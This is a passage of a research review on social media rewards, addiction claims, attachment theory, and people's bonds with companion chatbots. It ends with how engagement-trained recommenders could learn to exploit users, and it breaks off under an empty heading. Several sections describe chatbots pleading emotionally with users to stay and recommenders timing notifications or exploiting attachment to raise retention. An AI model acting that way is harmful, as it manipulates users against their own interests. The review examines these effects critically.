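Frequent posters seem to care less than infrequent posters about how each post did. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalyzed the Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used and found that likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. That comparison is hard to interpret because frequent posters have short gaps between posts by definition, so Anderson and Wood also followed about 120 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked each account roughly every 15 minutes to record which reactions had arrived before the next post.

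People with weak posting habits posted again sooner when their last post got more positive reactions. People with strong habits, who described posting "without thinking", posted at the same rate regardless of the reactions. Yet they said feedback mattered to them at least as much as it did to other users, and predicted that praise would make them post more. Anderson and Wood conclude that cues such as a place, a mood or the app's icon had come to trigger their posting automatically.

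Someone used to unreliable rewards might also persist, like a gambler, after a post that nobody liked. A week of observation can't distinguish this from habit, but a comparison of people who post equally often and have received either steady or erratic likes could. If only repetition matters, both groups should be equally indifferent to a post without likes.

Most people browse far more than they post, and the evidence on checking is weaker. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* found that people who expected more likes on a typical post checked social media more often, but the correlation was only 0.18, or about 3% of the variation. Expected likes weren't detectably related to total time spent or to problematic use. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking* found that people who use social media for enjoyment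 check somewhat more often, and suggests that uncertain rewards keep them in a state of anticipation, as slot machines do. That may be true, but people also often check for things they reliably enjoy.

Notifications combine a possible reward with a cue. A message such as "You have two new followers" might get people to check their phones because a buzz only sometimes brings good news, or because they have picked up the phone after a buzz thousands of times. Comparing notifications sent at fixed times with the same number sent at random times would help separate these explanations.

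### Are some people more sensitive to likes?

The effects are small on average but could be larger in vulnerable people. *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, July 2026) examined over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users. It tested whether people posted more on the day after their posts received more likes on average, and whether this link was stronger in people with depression.

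Mirea and colleagues used three datasets. One included 1,045 people who had tweeted about a depression diagnosis and 5,001 random users for comparison. Another had 601 people who answered a question about how often they had recently felt depressed, and the third had 1,089 who completed a standard questionnaire. In all three, likes were more positively related to later posting among people with more depression. This is surprising because laboratory studies usually find that depression weakens learning from rewards. Mirea and colleagues suggest that the small sums of money in those studies may not motivate people much.

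But the effects were very small. In the first dataset, a rise of one standard deviation in likes was associated with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in the next day's posts, and depression added 0.013. In the second, the average effect of likes was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for the previous day's posting.

In the third dataset, the average effect was negative (−0.017), so more likes went with slightly fewer posts the next day. Each standard deviation of depression raised the figure by about 0.008, so the negative effect would disappear only in people who scored roughly two standard deviations above average. For most people in that sample, being "more reinforced by likes" therefore meant being less discouraged by them. Mirea and colleagues think the negative average may reflect how few likes these users received, because likes encouraged posting more strongly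 in people who usually got more of them. The negative average would also fit the idea that people post again to make up for a post that got few likes.

Some of the results depended on how the researchers measured depression. In the second dataset, the link disappeared when they used the full five-point scale instead of dividing people into high and low groups. In the third, it was not significant for people who reported a doctor's diagnosis. Retweets showed the pattern in only one dataset. But the main finding held in three quite different samples, and the researchers had registered their plan for the third in advance, so it is probably not due to chance. The study can't show whether depression makes people more sensitive to approval or sensitivity to approval worsens depression. It also measured how many likes people got, not how unpredictable the likes were, so it isn't evidence that unpredictable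 rewards affect depressed people more than others.

### Does TikTok produce the signs of addiction?

The most direct test of the addiction comparison concerns watching videos. In the 2026 preprint *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues looked for three signs that researchers associate with drug addiction: unusually strong wanting, a gap between wanting and liking, and continued pursuit of a reward that has lost its value. They chose TikTok because critics often call its unpredictable rewards, endless scrolling and personalized recommendations addictive. They compared it with Netflix to separate the effects of these features from the appeal of entertainment in general.

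In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 came to a laboratory twice, once for TikTok and once for Netflix. They earned points by clicking a mouse quickly. The researchers told them that earning more points would let them spend more of a ten-minute wait on the app instead of reading magazines, but everyone got the same time. On each trial, a person could accept a challenge, such as clicking at 90% of their top speed for 17 seconds to earn five points, or refuse and wait the same length of time for one point.

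The researchers estimated wanting from these choices. In their model, the probability of accepting a challenge is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + *V*)))

*V* is the value of the offer, which rises with the points and falls with the effort, and α is the person's general readiness to accept. If *V* is 0, someone with an α of 0 accepts half the time, and someone with an α of 1 accepts 73% of the time. Gunschera and colleagues used α to measure wanting. To measure liking, they asked people how pleasant the app was while they were using it.

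The data gave weak evidence that people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally, being about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, and the evidence for this was strong, but the gap was larger because people liked TikTok less. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, the gap opens because wanting grows.

This result still matters for exploitation, because it suggests people may work about as hard for TikTok as for something they enjoy more. But ratings made during ten minutes of use don't show what people would endorse on reflection. The sessions also differed in that people had a minute to choose a Netflix show, while TikTok's feed chose for them.

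The second experiment took place online, with 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 who disagreed. It included a devaluation test, a standard way of detecting habits. A rat that presses a lever because it wants the food should press less after researchers make the food unappealing, but one that presses out of habit will carry on. The researchers made TikTok less appealing by showing it in shades of gray with the sound off. Everyone did the clicking task once for normal TikTok and once for this version, after trying each for a minute and a half.

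The self-described addicts showed no clear difference from the other group in wanting, though the evidence was close to uninformative. They liked normal TikTok more than the other group did, and their liking fell further when it turned gray and silent. When deciding whether to work for TikTok, they were, if anything, more responsive to this loss of value, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted from theories of addiction.

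But one surprising result of the devaluation test makes the others harder to interpret. Across the whole sample, liking fell by almost one standard deviation when TikTok lost its color and sound, but wanting did not change. Perhaps everyone kept pursuing a reward they no longer enjoyed much, whether or not they felt addicted. Or α may have been a poor measure of how much people wanted TikTok. Refusing a challenge meant sitting idle for up to 17 seconds, so people may have clicked mainly to avoid boredom or to comply with the task. If so, the equal wanting for TikTok and Netflix is weak evidence about either app. The study is still evidence against the claim that TikTok produces an obvious, drug-like rise in wanting, but it would be more convincing if α had fallen along with liking.

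### The dispute over "social media addiction"

The major diagnostic systems do not recognize social media addiction. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires adapted from those for substance addictions. The most widely used, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, covers preoccupation, changes in mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Critics object that questions written for drug users may make ordinary enthusiasm look like a disorder. But people's scores predict poor mental health better than their time on social media does.

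Gunschera and colleagues found no relation between scores on the Bergen scale and any of the three signs of addiction in either experiment. They suggest that the scale may measure distress or a feeling of lost control, and that treatments borrowed from drug addiction, such as abstinence, may not suit such problems. They don't conclude that people who feel addicted are mistaken about their distress, and they acknowledge that they didn't test other signs, such as reactions to cues or difficulty stopping.

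In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025), the philosopher Lorenzo Manuali argues instead from the design of social media. Manuali identifies four features that gambling and the more addictive video games share: numerical scores, uncertain rewards, a short wait for the next reward, and eye-catching lights, colors or sounds. To isolate uncertain rewards, Manuali points to "gacha" games, in which people pay for a chance at a character or item and the draw itself is the main attraction. Manuali argues that each feature probably makes an activity more addictive, and that strong versions of all four make addiction very likely.

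Social media has all of these features, but Manuali finds them in different activities. Posting involves scores and uncertain rewards, since nobody knows how many likes a post will get, while watching involves short waits and eye-catching design. As an example of shorter waits, Manuali cites split-screen videos, which show someone talking beside a mobile game, and compares them to slot machines that let people bet on several lines at once. In this account, speed and design therefore explain the appeal of scrolling, the activity people most often compare to pulling a slot machine's lever. Manuali could easily add uncertainty to the explanation, since nobody knows whether the next clip will be good.

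The experiments give this argument less support than one might expect. TikTok has strong versions of these features, yet people did not clearly work harder for it than for Netflix. Extra likes and replies barely changed how long most people spent on Twitter. The most habitual posters, who should be the most hooked if the argument is right, responded least to likes. A defender could reply that Netflix is also very compelling, and that addicts also carry on when the reward is poor. But if a strong response to reward and a lack of response both count as signs of addiction, testing the theory requires other evidence.

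A work inbox also has all four features: a count of unread messages, uncertain contents, an instant result and a bright badge. Many people check theirs too often, but few would put email in the same class as slot machines. Manuali says that the features come in degrees and that even all four together don't guarantee addiction. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to what to test, but a weak basis for concluding that a particular app is addictive.

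Part of the disagreement is about what "addiction" means. Manuali defines it as behavior such as craving, neglecting responsibilities and failing to cut down, and a person could show all of these without the kind of wanting that Gunschera and colleagues looked for. Settling the definition would not show whether unpredictable rewards cause any of this behavior.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how predictable likes or clips are while keeping the average reward the same. Lindström and colleagues changed the average number of likes, as did the Twitter experiment, and TikTok and Netflix differ in dozens of ways besides predictability. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, there is also no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and showing that they do would require design information that platforms don't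 publish.

The meme experiment could easily be adapted to test whether unpredictability matters. Everyone would average ten likes per post, but half the participants would get between 9 and 11 each time, while the other half would get a hundred on a random tenth of their posts and none on the rest. After a while, the likes would stop for everyone. If only the average matters, both groups should post at about the same rate while the likes last. If unpredictability itself has an effect, the group with erratic likes should post more during that time, or keep posting longer after the likes stop.

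More posting in the erratic group would not identify the cause, because the status theory also predicts it. Those users' last post would usually have done poorly, so they could hope for better with the next. How soon people post again after a big success would help to distinguish the explanations. After getting a hundred likes, they should post again sooner if likes reinforce posting, but wait if they are protecting their status.

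For feeds, researchers could have people rate a large set of clips, then show the same clips in different orders to others with similar tastes. Some would see a favorite at every fifth position, and others would see the same number of favorites at random positions. The researchers would need to record how long people kept swiping and which version they chose when offered both, since animals can work hard for uncertain rewards without preferring them. Twitter changed its rankings for a large experiment on likes, so a platform could run this test on its own users, but none appears to have published one.

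## Why do people become attached to performers, characters and machines?

People grieve when a series kills off a character they love, or when an update changes a chatbot's personality overnight. Likes and clips can also reward people, but hardly anyone grieves when one disappears. Attachment theory, the main theory of such bonds, began with the study of babies.

### Attachment in infants and adults

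The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants are born with a tendency to stay close to a protective adult, because closeness helped their ancestors survive. As Rajecki, Lamb and Obmascher (1978) explain in *Infantile Attachment*, the tendency works somewhat like a thermostat. An infant tolerates a certain distance from the adult. Hunger, illness, tiredness or a stranger shortens that distance, and the infant cries or crawls until the adult is near enough. Once the infant feels safe, it tolerates more distance again and goes off to play. The theory therefore predicts that a frightened infant will seek out its attachment figure even if that figure is what frightened it.

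This mechanism produces four behaviors. A child tries to stay near the figure (proximity seeking), turns to it when hurt or afraid (safe haven), explores more boldly when it is around (secure base) and protests when it leaves (separation distress). If the separation lasts, the child stops protesting and grieves, and may then form a new bond.

Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory with Bowlby, distinguished attachment from other kinds of affection. By her criteria, someone can love a friend dearly without being attached to them. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) lists these criteria. Any affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally and involves a particular individual whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to be near that individual and is distressed when they are kept apart. The bond is an attachment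 only if the person also looks to that individual for security and comfort and can use them as a base for exploring.

Rewards such as food do not explain why infants become attached to someone. Rajecki and colleagues cite a survey in which 22% of babies had formed strong attachments to people who had never taken part in their physical care. In Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys preferred a cloth-covered dummy to a wire one, regardless of which held the feeding bottle. Monkeys raised with only a wire dummy that fed them did not use it as a secure base.

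Ainsworth (1979) and her colleagues devised a laboratory test called the strange situation to compare infants. A one-year-old spends about twenty minutes in an unfamiliar room while the mother and a stranger come and go, and observers pay most attention to what the child does when the mother returns. Secure infants go to her, calm down and resume playing. Avoidant infants ignore her or turn away. Anxious-resistant infants cling to her but stay upset and often angry.

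In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied these patterns to romantic love. Their quiz in a Denver newspaper asked readers which of three descriptions fitted them best. A little over half chose the secure description, about a quarter the avoidant one and about a fifth the anxious one. Researchers now usually score adults on two scales, anxiety and avoidance, instead of sorting them into types. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes people high in anxiety as fearing rejection and craving closeness, and people high in avoidance as preferring distance. A person can score high on both. The scores come from questionnaires, with statements such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me", so they measure how people see their relationships in general, not whether they are attached to anyone in particular.

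### Does inconsistent care strengthen clinging?

If a caregiver responds only sometimes, a child might learn to cry louder and stay closer, because any cry could be the one that works. *The parental reflective functioning questionnaire* similarly describes anxious-resistant children as exaggerating their distress to get a response from a caregiver they see as unresponsive. If the same were true of adults, a chatbot that was warm on some days and cool on others could make its users cling to it.

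The evidence that inconsistent care makes children clingy is weaker than popular accounts suggest. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn found a correlation of 0.24 between mothers' sensitivity and their infants' attachment security, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. That figure concerns how well mothers responded, not how consistently. A mother who responds to half her baby's cries is both less predictable and less responsive than one who responds to all of them, so the two qualities need separate measures. *The Connection and Development of Unpredictability and Sensitivity in Maternal Care* (Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues, 2022) treats them as distinct. Parents and children also share genes and circumstances, so even a strong correlation would not show that the care caused the clinging.

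Animal experiments can control how the subjects are treated. Rajecki and colleagues describe one in which Fisher, in 1955, raised puppies under different regimes for three months, starting at about three weeks of age. One group had half an hour of friendly contact with an experimenter each weekday. Another had the same friendly contact plus a second half hour in which the same person punished any approach with rough handling, a switch or an electric shock. At 12 to 13 weeks, the puppies that were also punished spent 231% as much time beside the experimenter as those that had received only kindness. By 16 weeks, the figure had fallen to 141%.

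The puppies that received mixed treatment had also spent twice as long with the experimenter, so this result does not prove that mixed treatment strengthens a bond. Bowlby and Ainsworth themselves held that the amount of interaction determines whether an attachment forms. A fair comparison would have given the other group a full hour of kindness. Fisher also did not compare regular alternation with random alternation, so the experiment provides little evidence about unpredictability.

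Puppies that were only punished stayed near the experimenter 37% as much as kindly treated puppies did. Three of these six puppies never approached, so the other three must have averaged about 74%. Puppies kept away from people averaged 53%. Punishment alone therefore reduced approach on average but did not eliminate it.

Consistent neglect can also increase efforts to make contact. In another experiment, handlers stroked some six-month-old puppies that ran up to them and always ignored the others. After 25 days, the ignored puppies were running to the handlers more than twice as fast. They may have wanted contact more because they had had less of it. Someone who texts an emotionally distant partner more often may be doing so for the same reason.

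Harlow's colleagues built cloth dummies that blasted infant monkeys with compressed air for an average of 45 seconds every half hour. These monkeys clung to their dummies for 18.2 hours a day, about 10% longer than the 16.6 hours for monkeys whose dummies did nothing. The thermostat idea predicts such an increase, because a frightened infant with only one thing to cling to will cling to it. When monkeys could choose between a warm dummy and an unpleasantly cold one, they always chose the warm one, so clinging to a bad companion doesn't show that an infant prefers it to a good one.

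Rajecki and colleagues found something similar in their own work with chicks. An experimenter wearing a glove knocked some chicks over every ten seconds and stroked others. A third group had only a motionless glove. The chicks that were knocked over gave three times as many contentment calls as those with the motionless glove, and the stroked chicks gave twice as many as those knocked over. Even rough attention seems to have been better than none.

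They concluded that mistreatment does not prevent young animals from forming bonds. They could draw no conclusion about children because the literature on child abuse consisted mostly of conflicting case reports and anecdotes.

Later research on rats gives reason to doubt that the findings apply to adults. According to *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment*, pups in their first ten days cannot yet learn to avoid a smell paired with shock, and they approach it just as they approach one paired with stroking. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* attributes this to brain circuitry found only in infancy, and suggests that it evolved because a helpless animal needs a caregiver, even a bad one. An adult who downloads an app has no such need and can learn to avoid things that hurt.

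Some rat studies compare "predictable" with "unpredictable" shocks, but they are no evidence for or against an effect of inconsistency on attachment. *Stress-Induced Chronic Visceral Pain of Gastrointestinal Origin* describes pups that became attached to a peppermint smell after "predictable" shocks but formed no association after "unpredictable" ones. *Sexually dimorphic effects of early life stress in rat pups* explains that the "unpredictable" shock came two minutes after the smell, which was too late for the pups to connect them. The experiments did not compare pups that were shocked every time they smelled peppermint with pups that were shocked only some of the time.

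### Traumatic bonding

The best-known human version of the claim concerns abusive relationships. In 1981 Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that strong bonds form when one partner dominates the other and alternates abuse with apology and affection. In their account, the victim feels increasingly powerless and comes to depend on the abuser for relief. The theory combines attachment with the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

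Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*. They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 after physical violence and 25 after emotional abuse, and assessed them again six months later. The questionnaires covered attachment to the former partner, self-esteem, symptoms of trauma, the severity and intermittency of the abuse, and the balance of power. By the second assessment, attachment had fallen by about 27%. Total abuse, intermittency and power differences together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point, with intermittency and shifts in power among the strongest predictors.

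That is a large figure for a psychological study, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74. But it is for the three factors combined, and they are likely to occur together. A man who controls the money may also be more violent and better able to win forgiveness afterward. The result supports the theory's claim that the combination matters, but it does not show what intermittency would do without fear or dependence.

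The women were also interviewed after the relationship had ended, and a woman who still missed her partner might have remembered more good days between the bad ones. In that case, her attachment would have produced the high intermittency score, rather than intermittency producing the attachment. All the women had left, so the study could not compare them with women who stayed. It is also hard to say whether a 27% drop in six months is slow without a comparison group leaving ordinary relationships.

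A less noticed result casts doubt on the comparison with slot machines. In *The Battered Woman Syndrome* (1993), Dutton and Painter report that their measure of intermittency was unrelated to how predictable the abuse was. If a man is violent every payday and tender every Sunday, his abuse is intermittent but easy to predict. Intermittency was a good predictor of attachment, but apparently not because of the uncertainty that a gambler faces.

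Later work has not settled the matter. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* finds no widely accepted theory of why victims become attached to abusers, and *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, judges that the research is not rigorous enough for definitive findings. The term's meaning has also shifted. *The Invisible Abuser* quotes a definition that does not mention intermittency and covers any strong emotional tie a person has to someone who frequently harasses, beats or threatens them.

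Studies of human relationships have therefore never separated the effect of intermittency from the effects of fear, dependence and power. Doing so with real abuse would be unethical, but researchers could run a milder experiment. Three groups of people could talk daily with a partner whose total warmth over a month was the same for everyone. The partner would be lukewarm every day for the first group, warm and cool on alternate days for the second, and warm or cool at random for the third. If unpredictability strengthens attachment, the third group should miss the partner most. A chatbot could play the partner, since researchers already run trials that vary a chatbot's warmth.

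### Performers and characters

Horton and Wohl's 1956 paper on parasocial interaction described how radio and television hosts created what the paper called "intimacy at a distance". Hosts made small talk, looked into the camera and left pauses as though the audience had answered. One of the paper's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio program in which a woman spoke tenderly to an imagined lover and never gave her name. Listeners sent many letters, some proposing marriage. The program offered companionship to hold an audience long before software could, but every listener heard the same words.

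Researchers have since separated parasocial interaction, the feeling of being addressed during a program, from the parasocial relationship that may last between programs. Most of them started from a scale that Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell published in 1985. Viewers rate how far they agree with twenty statements about a favorite television newscaster. A typical statement is that the newscaster makes them feel as comfortable as if they were with friends. Rubin and colleagues expected lonely people to score higher but found no such link.

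Parasocial break-up is the distress people feel when a character leaves a show or a performer disappears. In a 2004 study, Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would feel if their favorite television character went off the air. They expected to react much as people do when a real relationship ends, and those with an anxious attachment style expected the most distress. This is some of the clearest evidence that attachment style matters for one-sided bonds, although people who worry about losing others might predict more distress than they would feel.

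A fan's bond with a performer can easily meet Ainsworth's criteria for an affectional bond. It can last for years, it concerns one irreplaceable person, and it hurts when it ends. A safe haven, meaning comfort from that person in times of distress, is harder for a performer to provide, because a singer cannot notice that a fan is crying. Fans can comfort themselves with a song, but the song does not respond to how they feel.

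### When the figure answers back

People apply social habits even to machines they have no bond with. *Trusting and staying with AI doctors* summarizes the "computers are social actors" view, which holds that people automatically apply social rules and expectations to computers, especially ones with humanlike features. In a classic experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer that then asked them to rate its performance. They rated it higher than people who answered the same questions on a different computer did, as though to spare its feelings.

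The effect may depend on novelty. In a 2023 replication with desktop computers, Evelien Heyselaar found no such politeness and suggested that people may now be too used to these computers. This is weak evidence about chatbots, which are newer and much more humanlike. People can also be polite to strangers without becoming attached to them, so these experiments better explain why people talk to chatbots as if they were people than why anyone would mourn one.

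Julian De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion apps combine features that no other attachment figure offers together. They reply, which celebrities don't, and they are available at any hour, even when friends are asleep. They also seem to understand, validate what the user says and appear not to judge. The apps adapt to individuals too. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that Replika companions tend to pick up a user's slang, humor and even typos.

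This explanation attributes attachment to consistency, whereas the traumatic bonding explanation attributes it to inconsistency. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) likewise describes attachment forming when people see a partner as safe and reliable. De Freitas cites research in which people became more attached to objects when those close to them seemed unreliable. Inconsistency may therefore matter mostly because it drives people away from each other and toward something steadier. A system optimized for usage could exploit attachment by always being dependable, without needing to alternate between warmth and coldness.

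The best evidence of attachment to chatbots from natural experiments comes from updates that changed them. In early 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and many users felt their companions had become different people. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both updates drew complaints, but the posts about Replika showed more sadness, language suggesting poor mental health and talk of having lost the companion entirely. In both communities, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure.

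Angry customers can also sound as if they are grieving, so the researchers asked active Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app, brand, car or game character as by losing their companion. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. They also rated their relationship with it as closer than any human relationship except family. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users rated their relationship with the chatbot as less close than all their human relationships.

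The contrast between mourning and disappointment is good evidence that Replika users feel more than annoyance at a worse product. But these users were predicting their grief, and they had chosen a companion app and kept using it. The Reddit comparison covers actual losses, but only among people who posted. The two updates also differed in what they removed, not only in how attached the users were. Some of the distress may have come from losing a sexual outlet or feeling cheated by the company.

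De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates could make users anxious, as inconsistent caregivers are said to do. This is plausible but untested. Some users respond by looking after the companion, and the Annenberg article discusses people guiding their partners through a system update. A company could trigger this caretaking just by changing its model for ordinary technical reasons.

### Who bonds with chatbots?

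The links between loneliness or anxiety and becoming attached are surprisingly weak. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users, about half of them aged 18–24 and the rest 48–54. After adjustment for age group, finding chatbots easier to deal with than humans correlated with attachment anxiety at 0.15 and with loneliness at 0.11, so they account for about 2% and 1% of the variation.

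Neither trait predicted how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they got from them. The adjustment for age matters because the younger group was lonelier, more anxious and used chatbots more, so without it a difference between generations could have been mistaken for an effect of loneliness. The link between loneliness and ease was clear only in the younger group, but the difference in this link between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

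Greenwood and Shang asked about general assistants such as ChatGPT, which most people use for practical tasks. Their survey could miss a small number of people who bond intensely, just as a survey of everyone who drinks would reveal little about alcoholism. Studies of problematic use find more consistent associations. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes repeated links with loneliness, social anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and insecure attachment. One study linked attachment anxiety with problematic use, emotional attachment to the chatbot and a tendency to see it as human.

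Nearly all of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, heavy use makes them lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, causes both. Following people over time would help, especially if researchers measured attachment anxiety before anyone installed the app. The questionnaires can also create some of the correlation between attachment anxiety and attachment to a chatbot, because someone who worries about being abandoned will probably agree with an item about feeling anxious when the chatbot is unavailable, whatever the chatbot is like.

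Time spent with an AI is a poor measure of attachment to it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing distress. *Human-AI attachment* proposes that people move through stages, first trying an AI out and continuing only if it meets their emotional needs. If so, a study of all users at a single point in time mixes people who are testing a chatbot with people who have come to rely on it, and the traits that lead someone to try one may differ from those that lead them to keep using it.

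### Is "attachment" the right word?

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment: they talk to the companion daily, mourn it when it changes, turn to it for comfort and perhaps use it as a secure base for other parts of their lives. The evidence for the last sign, which De Freitas acknowledges is the weakest, includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not.

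Khan and Blagrove think that researchers on robots and other artificial agents use the word "attachment" far too freely. They point to a review of 71 works on machine companionship that found more than fifty different variables being measured, and to another that concluded that existing questionnaires measure factors associated with attachment rather than attachment itself. In their view, researchers would have to show that people seek a machine out when distressed and explore more confidently because of it, not just that they like it, trust it or use it a lot.

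They also propose a less demanding category, the affective social bond, which requires that the person prefer this partner to a suitable alternative and that the partner measurably affect the person's emotional and bodily state. Frequent contact does not prove that either requirement is met. Infants do not always become most attached to the adult who does most of the feeding and washing, and someone with only one chatbot on their phone has had no chance to show a preference.

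By this standard, the evidence on comfort has a gap. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, but an attachment figure should be more comforting than a stranger. The result shows that chatbots can provide company, but it doesn't show that people had bonded with a particular one. The grief over Replika is better evidence, because users could still talk to a chatbot but wanted the old one back.

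Research on oxytocin, often called the hormone of love, doesn't seem to settle the dispute. Khan and Blagrove describe a system in which oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine help link a familiar partner to the brain's reward circuits. In prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, approaching a partner releases more dopamine than approaching a stranger. But oxytocin may not be essential for pairing even in these voles, because those bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs in a 2023 study.

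The evidence in humans is even weaker. A famous 2005 experiment suggested that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect. Nobody appears to have shown that a companion chatbot engages this system in its users. Activity in the brain's reward areas would not prove attachment, since seeing photographs with many likes produces it too.

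A behavioral test would be more informative. Researchers could give regular users of a companion app a stressful task, such as preparing a speech, and then let them talk either to their own companion or to an equally capable one with no shared history. If people chose their own, and their heart rate and distress fell further when they talked to it, the bond would be selective and the companion would be acting as a safe haven. Their own companion would also have more information about them, so the test should include a third companion with the same information but a different name and personality.

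The answer helps show what a chatbot exploits when it pleads with users to stay. De Freitas notes that emotional farewells kept people chatting in samples of the general public, who had no long relationship with the chatbot, so politeness or curiosity may have been enough. De Freitas predicts that these farewells will work better on people after an experimenter has strengthened their attachment, for example through repeated conversations or shared confidences. If they do not, the farewells must work through something other than attachment.

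## How could a recommender trained on engagement learn to exploit its users?

A recommender predicts how people will respond to each item and uses the predictions to decide what to show, without any theory of attachment or surprise. Whether this can lead to exploitation depends largely on which responses the system learns from and how far ahead it can learn to plan.

### From candidates to a score

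The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code, which gives an unusually clear view of a modern feed. It released a version in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, and updated it in May. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the overview that accompanies the code, the "For You" feed first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search of the whole network. A model adapted from the one behind the chatbot Grok then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The company also reports removing every hand-designed feature, so infuriating posts could do well even if no one wrote a rule favoring them.

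In a hypothetical recommender, a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A friend's photograph that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post that makes her angry, with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 and appears above the photograph. This can happen even when the predictions are accurate, because the score also depends on the weight given to each response.

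An earlier version of Twitter's formula had some protection against this. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that the formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would click "not interested" and appeared to ignore how long people would pause on a tweet. The institute considered it wise to ignore pauses, since people pause at plenty of things they would never choose to see.

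A system that scores each post separately can favor posts that provoke people, but it can't learn that a worse post now would make someone stay longer overall. To learn that, it needs feedback on a whole session or on whether the person comes back.

### Training for the next visit

Reinforcement learning provides such feedback. It trains a policy by trial and error to raise the total reward over a series of decisions. The reward is a number the software receives, not something the user enjoys. Cai (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou uses it to shorten the time between a user's sessions. According to Kuaishou Tech's *Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR) in Short Video Recommendation Systems*, other models already predict watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares. The policy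 chooses how to combine these predictions when ranking videos. Kuaishou has fully launched the system, and Cai reports that it raised retention and the number of daily users.

Those gains don't show why people came back. If viewers who grow attached to a particular performer return sooner, the policy could learn to give more weight to follows and repeatedly lead them back to that performer. This would suit viewers who enjoy the performer's company, but it would raise the reward just as much for viewers who wish they could stop watching.

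Other companies look for earlier signs that people will return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, a site for collecting images and ideas, that ranks items by the predicted chance that a user will save them and return to them later. This seems safer than optimizing for the next visit alone, because someone who returns to a saved recipe probably wanted the recipe.

Notifications let a system influence when people visit, not only what they see. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), the policy either sends a notification or puts it back in a queue for later. It takes into account when the user last visited and how often she came in the past week. Its goal is the discounted total of future visits,

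*R* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the number of visits in the current period, *r*₁ is the number in the next, and so on. γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less.

Taking future visits into account can lead such a system to send fewer notifications. Suppose a daily notification adds 0.3 visits on average and the discount factor γ is 0.95 per day. All later notifications are then worth 0.3 × 0.95/0.05 = 5.7 visits. Sending today's notification is worthwhile only if the chance that it makes the user turn notifications off for good is below about 5%. This calculation discourages pestering, but it doesn't account for whether the visits were worthwhile for the user, so the policy could still learn to hold a friend's message until the evening, when the user would otherwise have stayed away.

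Notifications can seem randomly timed even when they aren't. According to the notification paper, any decision problem of this kind has a best policy that involves no chance. But the user can't see the records that determine the timing, so the notifications may be as unpredictable to her as a slot machine's payouts. Randomness could still help the system if she began to anticipate the notifications and this didn't show up in its records.

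Recommenders are also starting to write some of what they send. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026), a paper on retention, cites PushGen, a 2026 system that generates push notifications with a language model. This makes recommenders more like chatbots, which can compose a personal appeal rather than only select existing items.

### Spacing and unpredictability

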